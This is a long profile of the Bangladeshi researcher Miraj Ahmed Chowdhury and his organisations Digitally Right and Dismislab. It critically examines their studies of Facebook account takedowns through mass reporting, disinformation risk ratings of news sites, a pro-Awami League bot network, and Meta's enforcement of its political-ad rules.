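# The career and public work of Miraj Ahmed Chowdhury, founder of Digitally Right in Bangladesh

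## From business reporting to a study of removed Facebook accounts, up to 2021

Miraj Ahmed Chowdhury is a Bangladeshi journalist and researcher who founded Digitally Right, a company in Dhaka that studies how technology affects public information. He began as a broadcast reporter covering business and economics. He then moved into media development, which strengthens journalism through training, research, funding and professional networks. In 2020 he published a study of why Bangladeshi journalists and activists were losing their Facebook accounts.

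Much of Bangladesh's public debate takes place on Facebook, which a foreign company owns, and people outside that company can rarely see why an account or a post disappears. Chowdhury tries to find out through research from Bangladesh. His research has some standing abroad. The Global Network Initiative (GNI), an alliance of technology companies, civil society groups, academics and investors, admitted Digitally Right as a member in 2024. In *GNI Welcomes New Member* (2024), its executive director, Jason Pielemeier, spoke of having relied on the company's work for several years.

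### Facebook, the law and the change of government

In Bangladesh, "social media" has mostly meant Facebook. In *How Critical Voices are Taken Down on Social Media* (2020), Chowdhury put the platform's share of the national market above 95%. Six months earlier, in *How Social Media Platforms Can Better Protect Sensitive Speech* (2020), he had put it at 85%, and he does not explain the difference in either post. On either figure, a journalist who lost a Facebook account lost most of the available online audience. By Chowdhury's count, at least 50,000 small traders also depended on the platform.

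The government could also prosecute online speech. The Digital Security Act, in force when Chowdhury did this research, set a maximum of 14 years in prison for "negative propaganda", and he put detentions under it at three a day. In *Editor's Pick*, a list of the best Bangladeshi investigations of 2021, Chowdhury drew attention to a series by the newspaper Prothom Alo, whose reporters had collected more than 2,600 case records from the Dhaka Cyber Tribunal, some under the Act and some under its forerunner. Of the 768 cases the tribunal had resolved, 97% ended in acquittal or involved allegations too weak to prove. For most defendants, the punishment was the arrest and the long proceedings. A separate analysis of 668 cases by the Center for Governance Studies, a Bangladeshi non-governmental organisation, found that journalists made up more than a fifth of the targets.

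Sheikh Hasina was prime minister throughout this period. The main opposition boycotted the January 2024 parliamentary election, demanding that a neutral caretaker government oversee the vote, according to GIJN's *Election Disinformation, Telegram Blackmailers, Water Lords*. That August, after weeks of deadly protests, Hasina fled the country, ending 15 years in power, according to GIJN's *Deadly Protests, Rising Seas, and Investigating Corruption*. An interim government ran Bangladesh for the next 18 months. According to Manab Zamin's *ছয় মাসে বিএনপি সরকার* (2026), a newspaper review of the new government's first six months, the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP) won a two-thirds majority on 12 February 2026, and Tarique Rahman took the oath as prime minister five days later. The study of Facebook accounts took place entirely under Hasina, while Chowdhury's later research covers the years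 before and after she lost power.

### Reporting, MRDI and GIJN Bangla

Little is on record about Chowdhury's years as a reporter beyond a few short biographies, presumably based on what he supplied himself. The fullest, *Miraj Ahmed Chowdhury*, is a staff page of the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), an international association of organisations that support investigative reporting. It describes more than a decade in journalism, mainly in broadcast, and a master's degree in International Relations. It also highlights two investigations, one that revealed Bangladeshi political leaders were lobbying in the United States and one into the Bangladesh Bank cyber heist, the theft of $81 million from the central bank's New York account in February 2016.

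None of the biographies names a broadcaster, dates a reporting job or explains what Chowdhury's reporting added to the heist story, which journalists in several countries were covering. The exact start of his career is also unclear. GIJN credited him with 14 years in journalism when it launched its Bangla edition in 2018, which suggests he started around 2004. Splice Media's *Miraj Chowdhury*, a 2024 speaker biography, gives nearly 18 years in journalism, research and media development combined, which suggests 2006.

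Chowdhury can hardly have investigated the heist before February 2016, and by November 2018 he was head of programme and communications at the Management and Resources Development Initiative (MRDI). He therefore probably left the newsroom between those dates, unless the two jobs overlapped.

MRDI is a Bangladeshi media development organisation. According to its *Our Team Members*, it trains journalists, especially in investigative work, and campaigns for the public's right to official information. The Daily Star's *From Chatlapur Tea Garden to Gothenburg*, an essay by a reporter from a tea-growing district, describes an example of this work. In 2004 MRDI's executive director, Hasibur Rahman, set out to bring into journalism 22 young people from indigenous and marginalised communities in the Sylhet region, including the reporter. Nearly two decades later, Chowdhury encouraged the reporter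 to apply for the 2023 global investigative journalism conference in Sweden. Before that trip, the reporter had never travelled further abroad than a town just across the Indian border.

By then Chowdhury was the network's Bangla editor. GIJN (2018) announced the Bangla edition, a partnership with MRDI, on 12 November 2018. It was GIJN's ninth regional edition, and Bangla, with some 242 million speakers, was its eighth language. The edition was to carry reporting techniques, notable stories, grants, fellowships and data sets. It began as a Facebook feed, and within two years Chowdhury was investigating how Facebook treated journalists.

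Chowdhury's most visible work as editor was an annual list of the best investigations from Bangladesh, compiled for each year from 2020 to 2023. The lists summarised other newsrooms' reporting. Chowdhury's stated criteria for the 2021 list were significance, novelty, impact, attention to vulnerable groups, and the depth and technique of the investigation. One entry was a television series on lead pollution from battery recycling near Dhaka, after which the authorities demolished 16 illegal factories. GIJN Bangla also covered reporting methods. A case study under its GIJN tag describes how reporters at a regional newspaper, Gramer Kagoj, investigated abuse of a maternity allowance by applying statistical survey techniques to interviews with 400 beneficiaries.

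Chowdhury has taught as well. Splice Media lists a past post as adjunct faculty in journalistic research, without the university or the years.

### The question behind the fellowship

In 2020 Chowdhury became one of six GNI-Internews fellows. Internews is an international non-profit organisation that supports independent media. According to the Global Network Initiative's *How GNI-Internews Fellows Are Putting GNI Participation into Practice* (2020), the fellows came from Africa, Latin America and South Asia, spent a year taking part in GNI's policy work, and each designed a research project on freedom of expression or privacy. The other five studied topics such as internet shutdowns in Uganda and website blocking in India. Chowdhury worked from MRDI and chose to study the removal of journalists' accounts.

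The study started with the case of Golam Mortuza, editor of the weekly Shaptahik. He lost access to his Facebook profile before the 2018 national election, recovered it after a long exchange of emails, and lost it permanently in May 2019. He opened a new account, but Facebook blocked it within months. Meanwhile, the daily New Age had named at least seven journalists, bloggers and political activists with similar problems, including its own editor, Nurul Kabir.

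In the research plan of June 2020, Chowdhury gave two possible reasons why Facebook was removing accounts. The government might be asking it to, or politically backed trolls might be falsely reporting critics for violations. The second tactic, mass reporting, involves many users reporting an account or post together to get it removed.

The evidence on government requests was contradictory. Facebook's transparency reports, which then ran to the end of 2019, showed hardly any profiles restricted at a government's request. But Bangladesh's National Telecommunication Monitoring Centre said it had persuaded Facebook to block 1,332 fake accounts, groups and pages, 71 of them connected with propaganda. Chowdhury concluded that accounts were not being removed through formal requests. That is reasonable, but it does not rule out informal ones. If officials pointed out an account and Facebook removed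 it under its own rules, the removal might never appear in a count of government requests. The two explanations can also overlap, since officials could encourage the people who file the false reports.

More than one side used mass reporting. A politician from the then ruling party complained that opposition activists had used it to get party supporters' profiles taken down, and the progressive blogger Ajanta Dev Roy said she had been banned three times after religious extremists reported her profile as fake.

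### What the study found

Chowdhury published the results on 1 December 2020. He had identified 40 Bangladeshi journalists, bloggers and activists whose accounts Facebook had reportedly disabled, and he interviewed 17 who had experienced this in the previous four years. In his data, which ran to July 2020, the number of disabled accounts rose sharply from 2018, the year of the national election. Some people had lost an account five or six times.

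The post gives most of its results as percentages. The table turns them back into people.

| Finding | Published share | Number of people it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Lost an account more than once | 56% | 9 of 16 |
| Never recovered the account and opened a new one | 53% | 9 of 17 |
| Rated Facebook's recovery process "very bad" | half | 8 of 16, or 8 or 9 of 17 |
| Rated the recovery process "good" | 18% | 3 of 17 |
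| Did not know that Facebook's rules existed in Bangla | 70% | about 12 of 17 |
| Found the Bangla translation bad or very bad | 65% | 11 of 17 |

The percentage in the first row does not match a sample of 17, in which nine people would be 53% and ten would be 59%. It matches nine out of 16, so one person probably did not answer that question. The last row comes from a small reading test in which respondents judged the first two paragraphs of the Bangla version of Facebook's Community Standards, the rules on what users may post.

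Eight of the 17 said that trolls had reported their profiles as fake. Facebook then requires the owner to prove that the account is authentic. One journalist, a sharp critic of the government, lost his account at this stage. Someone had opened a second profile in his name and sent Facebook "attested" identity documents. Facebook judged the real account to be the fake and kept to that decision despite his original papers. In another case, someone reported a blogger as dead and supplied "official" proof of death. Facebook "memorialised" the account, as it does with the profiles of people who have died.

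A woman journalist posted about a six-year-old girl wearing a veil. Radical religious groups called the journalist anti-Islamic, opened a fake account in her name and mass-reported her real one, which Facebook permanently disabled. She filled in the recovery forms several times without success. Another journalist got an account back after proving his identity at least ten times.

The respondents' complaints were consistent with these stories. They said that moderators did not understand the country, that people who lost accounts never got to speak to anyone at the company, and that it was hard to explain a Bangladeshi dispute to a foreigner by email in English.

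The study cannot show how often Bangladeshi journalists lose accounts, or whether critics of the government lose them more often than anyone else, because Chowdhury looked for people already known to have lost accounts. The post also does not explain how 40 became 17. With only 17 interviews, one person more or less moves any share in the table by about six percentage points. Even in a random sample, nine out of 17 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 31% to 74%. The rise from 2018 may be real, but people remember recent events better than old ones, and newspapers had lately begun to report such cases, which would have made the later ones easier to find.

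The study's evidence is weakest on why the accounts were removed. Respondents said that they had broken no rule and that trolls had reported them. They could see that Facebook had disabled the account and sometimes which rule it cited, but not who had complained or how many complaints there were. Chowdhury did not have Facebook's records, which would show this. If one accepts the respondents' accounts, the interviews establish fairly well how hard it was to reverse a mistake.

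### How false reports could mislead automated moderation

Chowdhury starts his explanation of how mass reporting might work with Facebook's description of its system. In a guide to its enforcement figures, the company said its software used machine learning to recognise patterns according to the type of violation and the local language. It also acknowledged that the software was not yet trained well enough to detect violations automatically at scale. User reports helped fill this gap by alerting the company to new problems and improving the signals the software relied on.

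A user's report therefore does two jobs. It asks for a decision about one account, and it may also help to teach the system what a violation looks like. An attack could exploit both, in roughly this order:

1. A group picks a target, and its members all report the account for the same supposed violation, such as impersonation.
2. The platform receives what look like many separate observations. A system that treats the number of reports as evidence will now rate the account as suspect, although all the reports stem from a single decision by the group.
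3. The software, or a moderator who does not read Bangla or know who the target is, accepts the complaint and disables the account.
4. The mistaken decision joins the stock of examples from which the software learns.
5. The software comes to associate innocent features of the account, perhaps its vocabulary or its subjects, with rule-breaking. Similar accounts then become easier to remove.

The first three steps are enough to silence one person. The last two would also harm people whom nobody had reported. Nathalie Maréchal, then a senior policy analyst at Ranking Digital Rights, which assesses technology companies on human rights, told Chowdhury that mass reporting had "a very real potential to skew the machine learning systems". Neither she nor Chowdhury had access to the system, so this is an expert's view of what could happen. Facebook's guide, as Chowdhury quotes it, does not show how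 much weight the number of reports carried. Facebook's own Civil Rights Audit had raised a related concern, that the company needed ways to test whether its AI models were accurate across different groups of people.

The study's two most striking cases can be explained without this theory. The impostor and the person who reported a living blogger dead both succeeded by using false documents. A more careful check of those documents might have helped the victims, but better training data would not have.

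### Facebook's own finding

Chowdhury's post cites Facebook's published rules and guides but includes no response from the company to the cases. Nine days later, on 10 December, Facebook published something close to a partial confirmation (Dhaka Tribune, *Facebook takes action against hackers in Bangladesh, Vietnam*, 2020). *Taking Action Against Hackers in Bangladesh and Vietnam* (Gleicher and Dvilyanski, 2020) announced that the company had removed the accounts and pages behind an operation against Bangladeshi activists, journalists and religious minorities, including some living abroad. Nathaniel Gleicher was Facebook's head of security policy, and Mike Dvilyanski was its manager for cyber threat intelligence.

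Facebook's investigators traced the operation to two Bangladeshi non-profits, the Crime Research and Analysis Foundation and Don's Team, also known as Defense of Nation. The two had worked together to report people for invented violations, including impersonation, nudity, terrorism and intellectual property infringement. They had also hacked accounts and pages, probably by compromising email and devices and by abusing Facebook's account recovery process. At least once, they took over a page through one administrator's account, removed the other administrators and disabled the page.

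This is much better evidence of coordinated false reporting in Bangladesh than the survey, because it comes from Facebook, which alone could see who had reported whom. It also matches the kinds of people Chowdhury had interviewed and one of the main pretexts they described. But Gleicher and Dvilyanski did not mention the study, name any victims, say how many accounts were lost, or connect either organisation to the government or a political party. It remains unknown whether these two groups were behind any of Chowdhury's 17 cases, or whether false reports had distorted the software's training.

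### The eight recommendations

The recommendations in the December post came from experts whom Chowdhury interviewed in addition to the 17 respondents. Besides Maréchal, he named Raman Jit Singh Chima of Access Now, Thenmozhi Soundararajan of Equality Labs, Grant Baker of SMEX and the digital rights activist Victoire Rio. The post presents the proposals as a joint list, without saying who suggested what:

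1. Facebook should tell owners before disabling an account, let them answer the complaint and review the answer before deciding. It should also make clear how it reaches such decisions.
2. Journalists and activists should learn what Facebook's system accepts in practice and how to avoid mistakes.
3. Digital security helplines, such as Access Now's, can take critical cases to Facebook. The experts regarded this as a short-term measure that would not scale.
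4. Facebook should work with local civil society to bring critical voices into "Crosscheck", its programme for ensuring that a person reviews a case before any sanction.
5. Facebook should employ more regional staff who speak the local language and know the context, and should develop ways to check those employees' own biases.
6. Independent auditors should regularly examine the data on which Facebook trains its AI, to find out how the system works and where it fails. Biased decisions by moderators can build a lasting bias into the software. Automated moderation should also be more transparent.
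7. Facebook should be more open about governments and political actors in South Asia that try to censor people, and its content teams in the Asia-Pacific region should engage more with civil society.
8. In the long term Facebook should change its business model, whose incentives the experts considered contrary to human rights. They thought that legislation and regulation in the United States offered the best route.

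The first proposal, advance notice, most directly addresses the problem described in the interviews, since almost every story involves a person who learned of the complaint too late to contest it. However, it would give a genuine impostor the same extra time. Crosscheck would protect those on its list, and established editors would probably get onto it before unknown bloggers. Educating users seems a little odd as a remedy for respondents who insisted that they had broken no rule, although most of them had not known that they could read the rules in Bangla. The audit of training data could settle whether mass reporting had trained the software to misclassify dissent as abuse, but it depends entirely on Facebook's willingness to open its data.

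### Leaving the MRDI staff

Chowdhury's staff post at MRDI ended soon after the fellowship, in 2021 according to GIJN. The note beneath GIJN's list of that year's best investigations still described him as overseeing MRDI's programmes, but it also repeated the "14 years" in journalism from the 2018 launch, so it was probably old text that nobody had updated. The note in *2022's Best Investigative Stories from Bangladesh* put the MRDI job in the past tense. He remained editor of GIJN Bangla at least until the 2023 list. By the 2025 list, *Lethal Firing Orders at Protests, Besieged Bawm Community*, the editor was SK Tanvir Mahmud, formerly of Prothom Alo.

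## Founding Digitally Right and Dismislab, 2021 to 2026

Chowdhury left MRDI's staff in 2021 and had founded Digitally Right by November of that year. The company's earliest dated work is a study of innovative news media in Bangladesh, which it carried out from 7 November to 15 December 2021 for International Media Support, a Danish media development organisation.

Digitally Right is a private limited company. Dismislab's *Transparency*, a statement on ownership and finances, names managing director Chowdhury and chairman Badruddoza Babu as the company's two founding directors. Babu is an investigative journalist who also works in media development and teaches at several universities.

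The founders said they wanted to give media and non-governmental organisations the research and skills to adapt to digital change. The researchers on their first study consulted 130 people and media outlets, identified more than 20 promising initiatives and examined 11 closely. Most of the editors they interviewed wanted training in digital storytelling and in reaching audiences online, according to International Media Support's *Bangladesh* (2021).

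The study also suggests why the founders may have preferred a company to a charity. Anyone registering a non-profit needed a ministry's approval and favourable reports from the intelligence agencies, and could wait two or three years. Foreign donations needed the consent of a bureau under the prime minister's office. A company can sell research to a foreign client instead. However, the researchers were describing the difficulties of news outlets, not explaining their own choice.

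The company now has three lines of work: digital rights, digital safety and countering disinformation. Nationality For All's directory entry *Digitally Right Limited* also lists projects on internet shutdowns, the governance of AI and civic technology.

### Rating 33 news sites

An early disinformation project, run with the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), assessed Bangladeshi news sites from July to December 2022. GDI is a non-profit that rates how likely news sites are to carry disinformation and wants advertisers to stop financing the riskiest ones. *Disinformation Risk Assessment* (Chowdhury and Alam, 2023) presented the results the following March. Shafiqul Alam was then the Dhaka bureau chief of the news agency AFP. Babu was one of three researchers on the project, with an AFP fact-checking editor and a journalism professor from Dhaka University.

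GDI defines disinformation as "adversarial narratives that create real world harm", which leaves out both falsehood and the intention to deceive. Its method gives each site two scores from 0 to 100, where 100 is best:

- For the content score, three analysts read 20 articles from each site without knowing who had published them. Ten came from the site's most shared articles on Facebook and ten from subjects that often attract disinformation, such as politics and health. The analysts answered 13 questions about each article's text and headline, then looked at how the site had presented it.
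- For the operations score, they answered 72 questions about each site's ownership, funding and editorial rules, and seven more about known breaches of those rules.

The overall score is the plain average of the two. GDI then places that score in one of five risk bands, which it derives from a reference set of other scores.

The 33 sites averaged 86 for content but only 29 for operations. Overall scores ranged from 46.7 to 64, with 17 sites rated medium risk and 16 high risk. The analysts found little bias or sensationalism, but they marked articles down for relying on too few sources and for crediting photographs vaguely, often just as "collected".

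| Operations indicator | Average score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | 69 | Almost all sites named a publisher, but none disclosed who ultimately benefited |
| Comment policies | 55 | Fifteen sites had switched comments off, which raised the average |
| Editorial guidelines | 32 | Most sites published no code of their own |
| Funding | 10 | Sites disclosed very little about their revenue |
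| Sourcing and bylines | 7 | No site had a byline policy |
| Accuracy | 3 | Twenty-eight sites scored zero |

The headline result sounds more alarming than it is because of how the scores are calculated. A site with the average content score of 86 would be high risk with an operations score of 28 and medium risk with 29. It would need about 52 to be low risk. If it published almost no policies and scored below 6, it would be in the maximum-risk band despite its content score. The sites differed mostly in how much they disclosed about themselves. Chowdhury and Alam acknowledged this and recommended that sites publish their funding, corrections policy and rules on sources.

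Such disclosure helps readers judge a site, but a site may not follow the corrections policy it publishes. The content score does not measure accuracy directly either. Its bias indicator covered misrepresented facts, but none of the ten indicators required the analysts to check an article's claims independently. An average of 86 therefore gives little indication of how many outlets published false or misleading content. Chowdhury and Alam themselves cited a count by BOOM Bangladesh, a fact-checking organisation, which found that 40 mainstream outlets had done so in 2022.

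GDI told each site its own rating but did not publish individual ratings, to avoid shaming outlets. It intended to share results with the advertising technology industry, so an outlet's income could depend partly on a score its readers could not see.

### How Dismislab began and how it works

Chowdhury and Alam counted only four fact-checking organisations in Bangladesh. By then Digitally Right was starting its own, Dismislab, whose name combines "disinformation" and "misinformation" with a pun on "dismiss".

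Sources differ on when Dismislab began. *Our journey*, a review of 2024 by Minhaj Aman, then Dismislab's research lead, says it began "just two and a half years ago", which means about the middle of 2022. Wikipedia's *Dismislab* gives December 2022. Perhaps the research began in the summer and the public launch followed in December, but neither source explains the difference.

Dismislab publishes fact-checks, research, media literacy articles and criticism of the media's mistakes. According to Aman, the staff choose claims by the harm they could do to "beliefs, communities, or the state", whether or not they have spread widely. After discussing a claim among themselves and consulting experts, the staff publish only if they can prove it both false and harmful.

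So Dismislab's silence about a rumour does not mean the rumour is true. The staff may have found it harmless, or failed to disprove it. The test of harm also relies heavily on judgement, since nobody can measure harm to a belief. Harm to the state is an awkward criterion in a country whose government had been prosecuting people for "negative propaganda". The danger is limited because Dismislab must also prove a claim false, and so cannot act against it merely for being damaging.

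Under Dismislab's editorial policy, researchers work mainly from publicly available sources and list them at the end of each piece, so readers can retrace most of the checks. Researchers may add comments from experts or witnesses if they explain how they reached their conclusion. They may not rely on anonymous sources, which must make it hard to use evidence from insiders who are afraid to be named. Dismislab also commits its staff to the policies of the International Fact-Checking Network, which sets common standards for the field.

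In 2024 Dismislab's staff of about half a dozen published 183 pieces, including 139 fact-checks and 28 long research articles. Aman counted at least 117 news reports that cited or republished the work. He also reported readers' complaints that Dismislab reached too few people, used social media poorly and published too few fact-checks.

The year was difficult to cover. After Hasina's fall, there were attacks on religious minorities, and people also circulated inflated casualty figures and false stories of attacks. A fact-checker who corrected an exaggeration could easily seem to deny the violence. Aman wrote that the experience had taught the team to take more care.

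### The comments under an article about printers

Dismislab's most widely discussed investigation of 2024 started on 21 June, when the news site bdnews24.com posted an article on Facebook about the invisible codes that colour printers leave on paper. Dozens of accounts commented that they were looking forward to a fair national election and mocked the BNP for being afraid to take part, although the election had already taken place in January.

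Aman, Das and Abrar, in *A coordinated political bot network on Facebook exposed*, traced the comments to a network of 1,369 accounts that supported the Awami League, Hasina's party. Chowdhury did not sign the investigation. The three researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They searched Google for each of 109 comments under the printer article and found 196 other Facebook posts with similar ones.
2. They collected all 35,930 comments on the 197 posts.
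3. They kept only comments whose wording appeared more than ten times. This left 21,221 comments, which repeated just 474 texts.
4. They examined the accounts that had posted them, looking at names, pictures, friends and activity.

Each text had appeared about 45 times on average, sometimes with the same spelling mistakes. Of the 474 texts, 86% attacked the BNP or its leaders, and the rest praised the government and the Election Commission or called for a peaceful vote. The accounts posted the texts on 42 pages, mostly those of well-known media outlets and the BNP.

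The profiles looked fake. About three-quarters had women's names. Among the 1,122 that were not locked to strangers, 70% used pictures taken from elsewhere on the internet and 93% had no public posts beyond profile and cover photos. Eight accounts under different names had uploaded the same man's picture on 30 November 2023.

The best evidence of automation is that the accounts posted election comments under 61 unrelated stories, including one about a bank robbery and another about a cricket match. "EC" is a common abbreviation for the Election Commission, and in Bangla script the same letters occur inside words such as "ICU", "crisis" and "MIC", the abbreviation for the printers' code. Software searching for those letters would make this mistake, which a person reading the posts would be unlikely to make. Naeemul Hassan of the University of Maryland, who reviewed the results, agreed that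 they suggested the use of computational tools. The researchers acknowledged that they had no direct evidence of automation.

The researchers had even less evidence of who ran the network. Most of the unlocked accounts followed one or both of two pages, one of them called Awami League Media Cell, which is consistent with a party operation but also with the work of a contractor or an enthusiastic supporter. The researchers also could not tell how common such comments were on Bangladeshi Facebook. These comments made up 59% of the total on the posts they studied, but they had selected those posts because they contained such comments, so the figure cannot be applied to other posts, and they did not measure whether the comments changed anyone's mind.

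Dismislab published the findings after Hasina had fled, when criticising her party was much less dangerous than it had been in June. The network's supporters, or others like them, remained active. In November 2025, *Pro-Awami League network discredits media and critics with review bombing* (Das and Raso, 2025) described more than 1,000 accounts posting bad reviews to lower the Facebook ratings of the party's critics. Within hours, Dismislab's page received over 600 negative reviews. Raso found people in Facebook groups urging others to join in, which the researchers had not seen in the original campaign. The tactic resembles mass reporting, but it damages a page's reputation instead of getting the page removed.

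### The people and the wider work

Aman was a fact-checker at BOOM Bangladesh before Dismislab, and his CV also lists him as co-founder of the group Activate Rights. By August 2026 he no longer appeared among the staff, and nobody else had the title of research lead.

Dismislab's *Who We Are* then listed nine people. Partho Protim Das, co-author of both Facebook investigations, managed research on data and technology. ASM Ferdous Rahman, a data journalist, was deputy manager of Dismislab, and Rummana Ferdous Fagun was deputy manager for research. Ahamed Yaseer Abrar had become senior research officer. The three research officers, Tasnim Tabassum Munmun, Md. Touhidul Islam and Noshin Tabassum, had all been Dismislab fellows in digital verification. Saeed Mahmud Sohrab was responsible for the technology, and Sudeshna Mohajan Arpa was a research associate. Titir Abdullah was head of research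 at the parent company in November 2025, according to DigiBangla Tech's *Disinformation Dilemma* (2025).

Less is public about the company's other two lines of work. Its digital rights work includes a partnership with the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), whose volunteers run software that tests whether internet providers are blocking websites or apps. That could be useful in a country with a history of shutdowns, but OONI's *Digitally Right*, a short partner listing, gives little idea of what the two do together.

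Digitally Right also runs the Bangladesh Tech Policy Fellowship for technologists, researchers and people who work on policy. Fellows develop proposals on subjects such as privacy, cybersecurity and freedom of expression. The grants site fundsforNGOs listed an application deadline of 15 January 2026. The fellowship resembles the one that brought Chowdhury into this field in 2020, except that a Bangladeshi organisation selects the fellows.

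Digitally Right trains at-risk journalists and activists in digital safety, as the Global Network Initiative noted when the company joined. Chowdhury may also have led research on the subject. His profile on Happenstance, which was generated automatically and could be wrong, lists surveys and interviews about journalists' digital and physical safety before elections. It omits how many journalists took part and what they reported.

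Dismislab's ownership statement still listed Chowdhury as managing director in July 2026. The statement also listed him as GIJN's Bangla editor, a post someone else held by the time of the 2025 list, so it was partly out of date. In 2024, Splice Media listed him as a board member of MRDI, his former employer; the Sustainable Journalism Partnership, an international network; and What To Fix, which works on the conduct of technology platforms. What To Fix lists him on its supervisory board.

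### Who pays, and who decides

Digitally Right funds Dismislab with revenue from its research and other business, and hopes eventually to find a separate business model for it. An independent firm audits the company's accounts every year, but the ownership statement does not name the clients or funders behind the revenue. International Media Support commissioned the 2021 study, and GDI worked with the company on the news sites, but these two projects do not show where the company's income as a whole comes from.

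Chowdhury and Alam asked news sites to publish their funding as well as their ownership, so that readers could spot conflicts of interest. Dismislab's own disclosure falls short of this. It names the two founding directors and describes its funding sources in general terms, which is more than many of the 33 sites did, but readers still cannot tell whether a particular client has an interest in a particular investigation.

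Dismislab says that its owners do not intervene in its editorial decisions and that the parent company has authority only over finances and operations. It also denies any influence from partisan, ideological, religious or business interests. Still, whoever controls finances and operations can decide how many researchers Dismislab employs and whether it can afford a long investigation. The separation may work well in practice, but it depends on the restraint of the two directors, and outsiders have no obvious way to test it.

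Digitally Right's membership in GNI raises a different problem, because Dismislab investigates the conduct of some other members. Digitally Right joined GNI's civil society constituency on 3 September 2024, although it is a company. *GNI Releases Policy Brief on Independent Regulation for Bangladesh’s Digital Future* (Anjum, 2026) lists Google, which owns YouTube, and Meta, which owns Facebook, among the other members.

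Chowdhury said he joined to learn about technology policy and to bring "ground perspectives from countries like Bangladesh" into the discussion. In 2020 he had interviewed people who could not reach anyone at Facebook, so the appeal of meeting regularly in the same forum as the company is obvious. Membership does not mean that either company pays Digitally Right or sees its findings in advance. It might make him reluctant to embarrass fellow members, though Dismislab has continued to publish investigations of abuse on Facebook since he joined.

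## Studies of political advertising and payments on Meta's platforms, 2023 to 2026

On 25 December 2023, two weeks before a parliamentary election, Digitally Right published "Hits and Misses", a study of political ads on Facebook. It examined how well Meta enforced its requirement in Bangladesh that political advertisers identify themselves. The study found that Meta failed to apply the rule to some ads that fell under it and applied it to others that did not. Dismislab has since studied political ads at two more elections, as well as gambling ads, false videos and payments to politicians.

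### From the advertiser's declaration to the Ad Library

Meta introduced its rules for political ads in May 2018. According to Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics*, they cover ads by, for or about a candidate, political figure or party, ads about any election, and ads about "social issues". An ad is supposed to pass through these stages:

1. The advertiser goes through an authorisation process, in which Meta checks who and where the advertiser is.
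2. The advertiser declares the ad political and attaches a disclaimer, the "paid for by" notice. It must come with a working phone number, email address, website and street address.
3. Meta reviews the ad, largely with software. If Meta judges the ad political and finds no disclaimer, it rejects the ad.
4. If an undeclared ad gets through, Meta's software or a user's report may still flag it while it is running. Meta then stops the ad and adds it to the political section of the Ad Library, its public archive of advertisements.
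5. The Ad Library keeps political ads for seven years, with the range of spending, the audience and the advertiser's name, as Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards* explains. Other ads normally stay only while they are running.

The last rule makes Meta's mistakes hard to study. When Meta misses a political ad, the ad leaves the archive when it stops running. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings*, on a 2022 audit of 33.8 million Facebook ads, notes this problem. Researchers can study the ads Meta recognised as political after they end, but they have to find the others while they are running.

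### "Hits and Misses"

Newspapers credited the study to Digitally Right, and Chowdhury represented it publicly. Md. Pizuar Hossain, who teaches law at East West University in Dhaka, was also involved. The data covered the year starting 7 September 2022, when Meta began publishing figures on political ad spending in Bangladesh. The New Nation's *Political parties spend Tk 4cr on Facebook adverts* gives the totals as 62,455 ads and $369,786, or about $6 an ad.

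Prothom Alo's *How much parties spend on political advertising in Facebook* describes most of the design:

1. The researchers took the 355 pages that had each spent more than $100 on political ads during the year.
2. Of these pages, 72 described themselves as political. The other 283, which included businesses and news outlets, had published 43,630 ads. The researchers sampled 1,420 of them and judged whether each was really political.
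3. They checked the contact details behind 314 disclaimers.
4. To find ads that Meta had missed, they searched the Ad Library for 30 keywords on four days spread over four months.

They also analysed 683 ads that Meta had stopped for lack of transparency.

| Finding | Published result | Number it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled ads wrongly classed as political | about 25% | about 355 of 1,420 |
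| Same error among ads from commercial pages | 43% | not published |
| Disclaimers with vague or insufficient addresses | 79.6% | 250 of 314 |
| Disclaimers with complete, working addresses | 16.9% | 53 of 314 |
| Disclaimers giving a Facebook page instead of a website | 58% | 182 of 314 |
| Political ads that Meta had not detected | 50 | 24 of them from politicians' or parties' pages |

The 355 misclassified ads match the number of pages in the first step only by coincidence.

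Many of the misclassified ads were for textbooks, novels, jobs, visas or study abroad, according to The Business Standard's *Meta falls short in detecting political ads in Bangladesh* (2023), which drew on Digitally Right's press statement. Meta classified ads for household appliances and a matchmaking service as political, apparently because of the word "Minister". It also misclassified ordinary product promotions if a politician owned the company.

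The 25% is a share of ads already in the political archive. Most commercial ads in Bangladesh never enter that archive, so the figure is not Meta's error rate for all of them. It also may not hold for all 43,630 ads. The sample averages almost exactly five ads for each of the 283 pages, and if the researchers took about five from each, small pages counted as much as large ones. Advertisers may have made some of the errors themselves, since a cautious business can declare a nonpolitical ad political.

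These errors also affect the spending total. Newspapers reported that parties and politicians had spent $369,786, but that figure includes ads for textbooks and appliances that were wrongly classified as political, and it leaves out the political ads that Meta missed, so nobody knows whether it is too high or too low.

Meta ran ads from nine advertisers, including two politicians and a mayoral candidate, who had supplied none of the required contact information. Nearly half of the disclaimers gave only a district as the address. Meta evidently made little effort to check what advertisers entered.

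### How often does Meta miss a political ad?

The 50 undetected ads were clearly political. More than 90% named a party or political figure in the text, and 72% showed leaders' photographs or party symbols. Meta sometimes classed an ad as political on one page and missed an identical ad on another. One political ad ran undetected for 372 days and received a million impressions.

The 50 ads show that Meta misses obvious political ads, but not how often. To calculate a rate, the researchers would have needed the total number of undeclared political ads, including those that used none of the 30 keywords and those that ran between the search days. Comparing the 50 ads with the year's 62,455 archived ads would be meaningless, because the researchers found the 50 in four days of searching, while the archive figure covers twelve months.

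Bouchaud and Liénard (2024), in *Beyond the Guidelines*, estimated that Meta caught only 7.7% of undeclared political ads in 16 European Union countries. They could estimate this rate because EU law requires Meta to archive every ad aimed at people in the EU, political or not. Over 60% of the ads that Meta moderated as political fell outside its own definition of a political ad.

Bouchaud, Faddoul and Çetin (2024), in *No Embargo In Sight*, labelled more than 3,000 ads in 14 languages by hand and trained a language model to recognise political ads from their text. They then ran the model on all 30 million ads launched in 16 countries in January and February 2024, and estimated Meta's detection rate at below 5%. The rate was 22.8% in Ireland, the only English-speaking country in the study, and 3.9% in Hungary. The same neglect of smaller markets and languages may affect Bangla ads, but no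 comparable measurement exists for Bangladesh.

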